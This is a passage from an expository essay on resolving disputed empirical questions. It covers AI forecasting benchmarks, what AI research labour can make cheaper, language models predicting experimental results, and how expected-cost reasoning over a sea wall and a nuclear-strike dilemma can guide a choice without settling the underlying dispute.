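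AI forecasters are now close enough in accuracy to the best human forecasters that their records matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts the same questions to models and people. In October 2025, superforecasters led with an error score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The institute estimated from the trend that models would draw level in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have come out since, so parity in late 2026 is quite plausible, though this is an extrapolation rather than a measured result.

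These forecasting scores come mostly from questions that resolve within months and are about what will happen rather than what caused it. A model that predicts next quarter's growth very well may be no better than others at estimating how much a stimulus contributed to it.

Unlike human forecasters, models could build a long-range track record without waiting for the events they predict. A developer could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it about the following thirty years, and score the answers the same day. The record would be imperfect, because it would be hard to keep later information out of the training data and the answers would not be independent of each other, since they would all concern a single course of history.

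### What AI labour makes cheaper

AI can do a growing share of research work, which makes some experiments cheaper. The saving depends on what makes the experiment expensive. Even if AI had planned and analysed the Kenyan cash-transfer trial for free, the researchers would still have needed over $10 million for the transfers.

| Dispute | What AI labour can make cheaper | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
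| Whether deworming raises adult earnings | Finding former pupils and analysing the data | Twenty years, or permission to leave infected children untreated |
| How much a national stimulus adds to output | Reading old budgets and repeating the analysis in many ways | More recessions, or a government that will act by lottery |
| What Soviet officers in Cuba had heard from Moscow | Translating and searching the archives | Access to closed files, or a record of orders that nobody wrote down |
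| Whether flight software fails once in ten billion hours | Writing and running simulated flights | Proof that the simulations include every dangerous condition |

AI would still be useful for a question like the one about immigration, on which 73 teams disagreed. It could run hundreds of analyses for less than one team would cost, showing the judge how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. But if copies of a single model ran all the analyses, they might make similar choices and hide the disagreement.

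AI can also search for tests that nobody has thought of, as it did in the dispute over minority faces. This may matter more than cheap analysis, since a better design can need far fewer observations. But AI labour changes very little in some disputes that depend on the number of countries or crises, because it can't add to that number. For example, there are only 34 American recessions to study, however many AI economists work on them.

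### Predicting an experiment instead of running it

The most ambitious way to save money is to have a model predict an experiment's result instead of running the experiment. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), using 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would, and used the simulated answers to predict 476 effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. For studies that were still unpublished, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90. The model tended to get the order of the effects right but exaggerate their size.

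Survey experiments are close to ideal for a language model to predict, since both the treatment and the outcome consist of words. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder task, predicting which of two ideas for improving AI systems would do better when researchers tried both. For ideas about language processing, a specially trained system based on GPT-4.1 was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%. Leading models without the special training also did no better than chance.

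If the system is right 64.4% of the time whichever idea is better, its prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Someone who gave an idea a 20% chance of being better would move to 31% after the system picked it. A judge who treated the prediction as an experimental result would be mistaking weak evidence for decisive evidence.

Model predictions are most trustworthy where a real test would be cheapest, because researchers can measure their accuracy only where they have run the real experiments. The 0.85 is evidence about the next survey experiment because that experiment resembles the last 70, but there is no similar set of randomized national stimulus programmes against which to check a model's prediction of the next one.

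Models can still help a judge decide how to spend a limited budget. If a well-tested model predicts the same result for a nominated experiment as both debaters do, the judge will probably learn little from running that experiment and can save the money for one where the predictions differ.

### Choosing without an answer

People sometimes don't need to settle a dispute, because the same choice is sensible whichever side is right. Suppose a coastal city needs a sea wall, and Alice and Bob disagree about whether the sea will rise a little or a lot by the end of the century. Alice puts the chance of a large rise at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%. The city can build an ordinary low wall or one with foundations wide enough for engineers to raise it later. The table gives the total cost over the century, including flood damage, in billions of dollars.

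| | Small rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low wall | 4 | 30 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 5 | 12 |

With Alice's probabilities, the expected cost is $24.8 billion for the ordinary wall and $10.6 billion for the wide foundations. With Bob's, it is $9.2 billion and $6.4 billion. Both should choose the wide foundations, although they disagree as much as before. Anyone who gives a large rise more than about a 5% chance should make the same choice. The city could also build a high wall immediately for $11 billion, but only someone more than 86% sure of a large rise should prefer that.

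A judge might never reach a sound verdict in a debate about how far the sea will rise. To choose a sea wall, the judge only needs to accept that the chance of a large rise is between 5% and 86%, a leaf claim that is much easier to defend. Even a perfect forecast would then save the city no more than $1 billion.

Wide foundations for the sea wall are a good choice partly because the city can watch the sea level and raise the wall in time. An option to change course later has little value if nobody will ever learn whether to use it. A government can end a stimulus after a year, but if economists still can't tell whether it is working, the government has no better evidence to base that decision on than it had at the start. Kennedy's 1962 quarantine of Cuba was more like the sea wall, because it left him free to invade or settle later, and he learned more from the Soviet response within days.

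Sometimes every option is irreversible. Suppose a hostile government will finish its first nuclear weapon this year, and its rival must decide whether to attack the factory. An attack would cause 50 units of harm whether Waltz or Sagan is right about nuclear weapons. Letting the weapon go ahead would cause no harm if Waltz is right, but an expected 200 units if Sagan is right, because the new arsenal may lead to disaster. Attacking causes less expected harm for anyone who gives Sagan's view more than a 25% chance, so Alice, who gives it 10%, would hold back, and Bob, who gives it 50%, would attack.

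The rival has no equivalent of the wide foundations, because it can't undo a war and governments rarely give up nuclear weapons once they have them. If it waits for more evidence, it in effect lets the weapon be built. It could try to avoid the worst possible outcome, which would mean attacking, because holding back could lead to 200 units of harm and attacking to only 50. But if the attack might start a war that caused 300 units of harm, the same rule would favor holding back. The choice then depends on how bad the war would be, which is another counterfactual that no experiment can test.

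With the original figures, someone who gives Sagan's view a 25% chance expects 50 units of harm from either choice. If she could learn who was right before choosing, she would expect only 12.5, because she would attack only if Sagan was right. In the sea wall case, by contrast, the city could get most of the benefit without knowing the answer.
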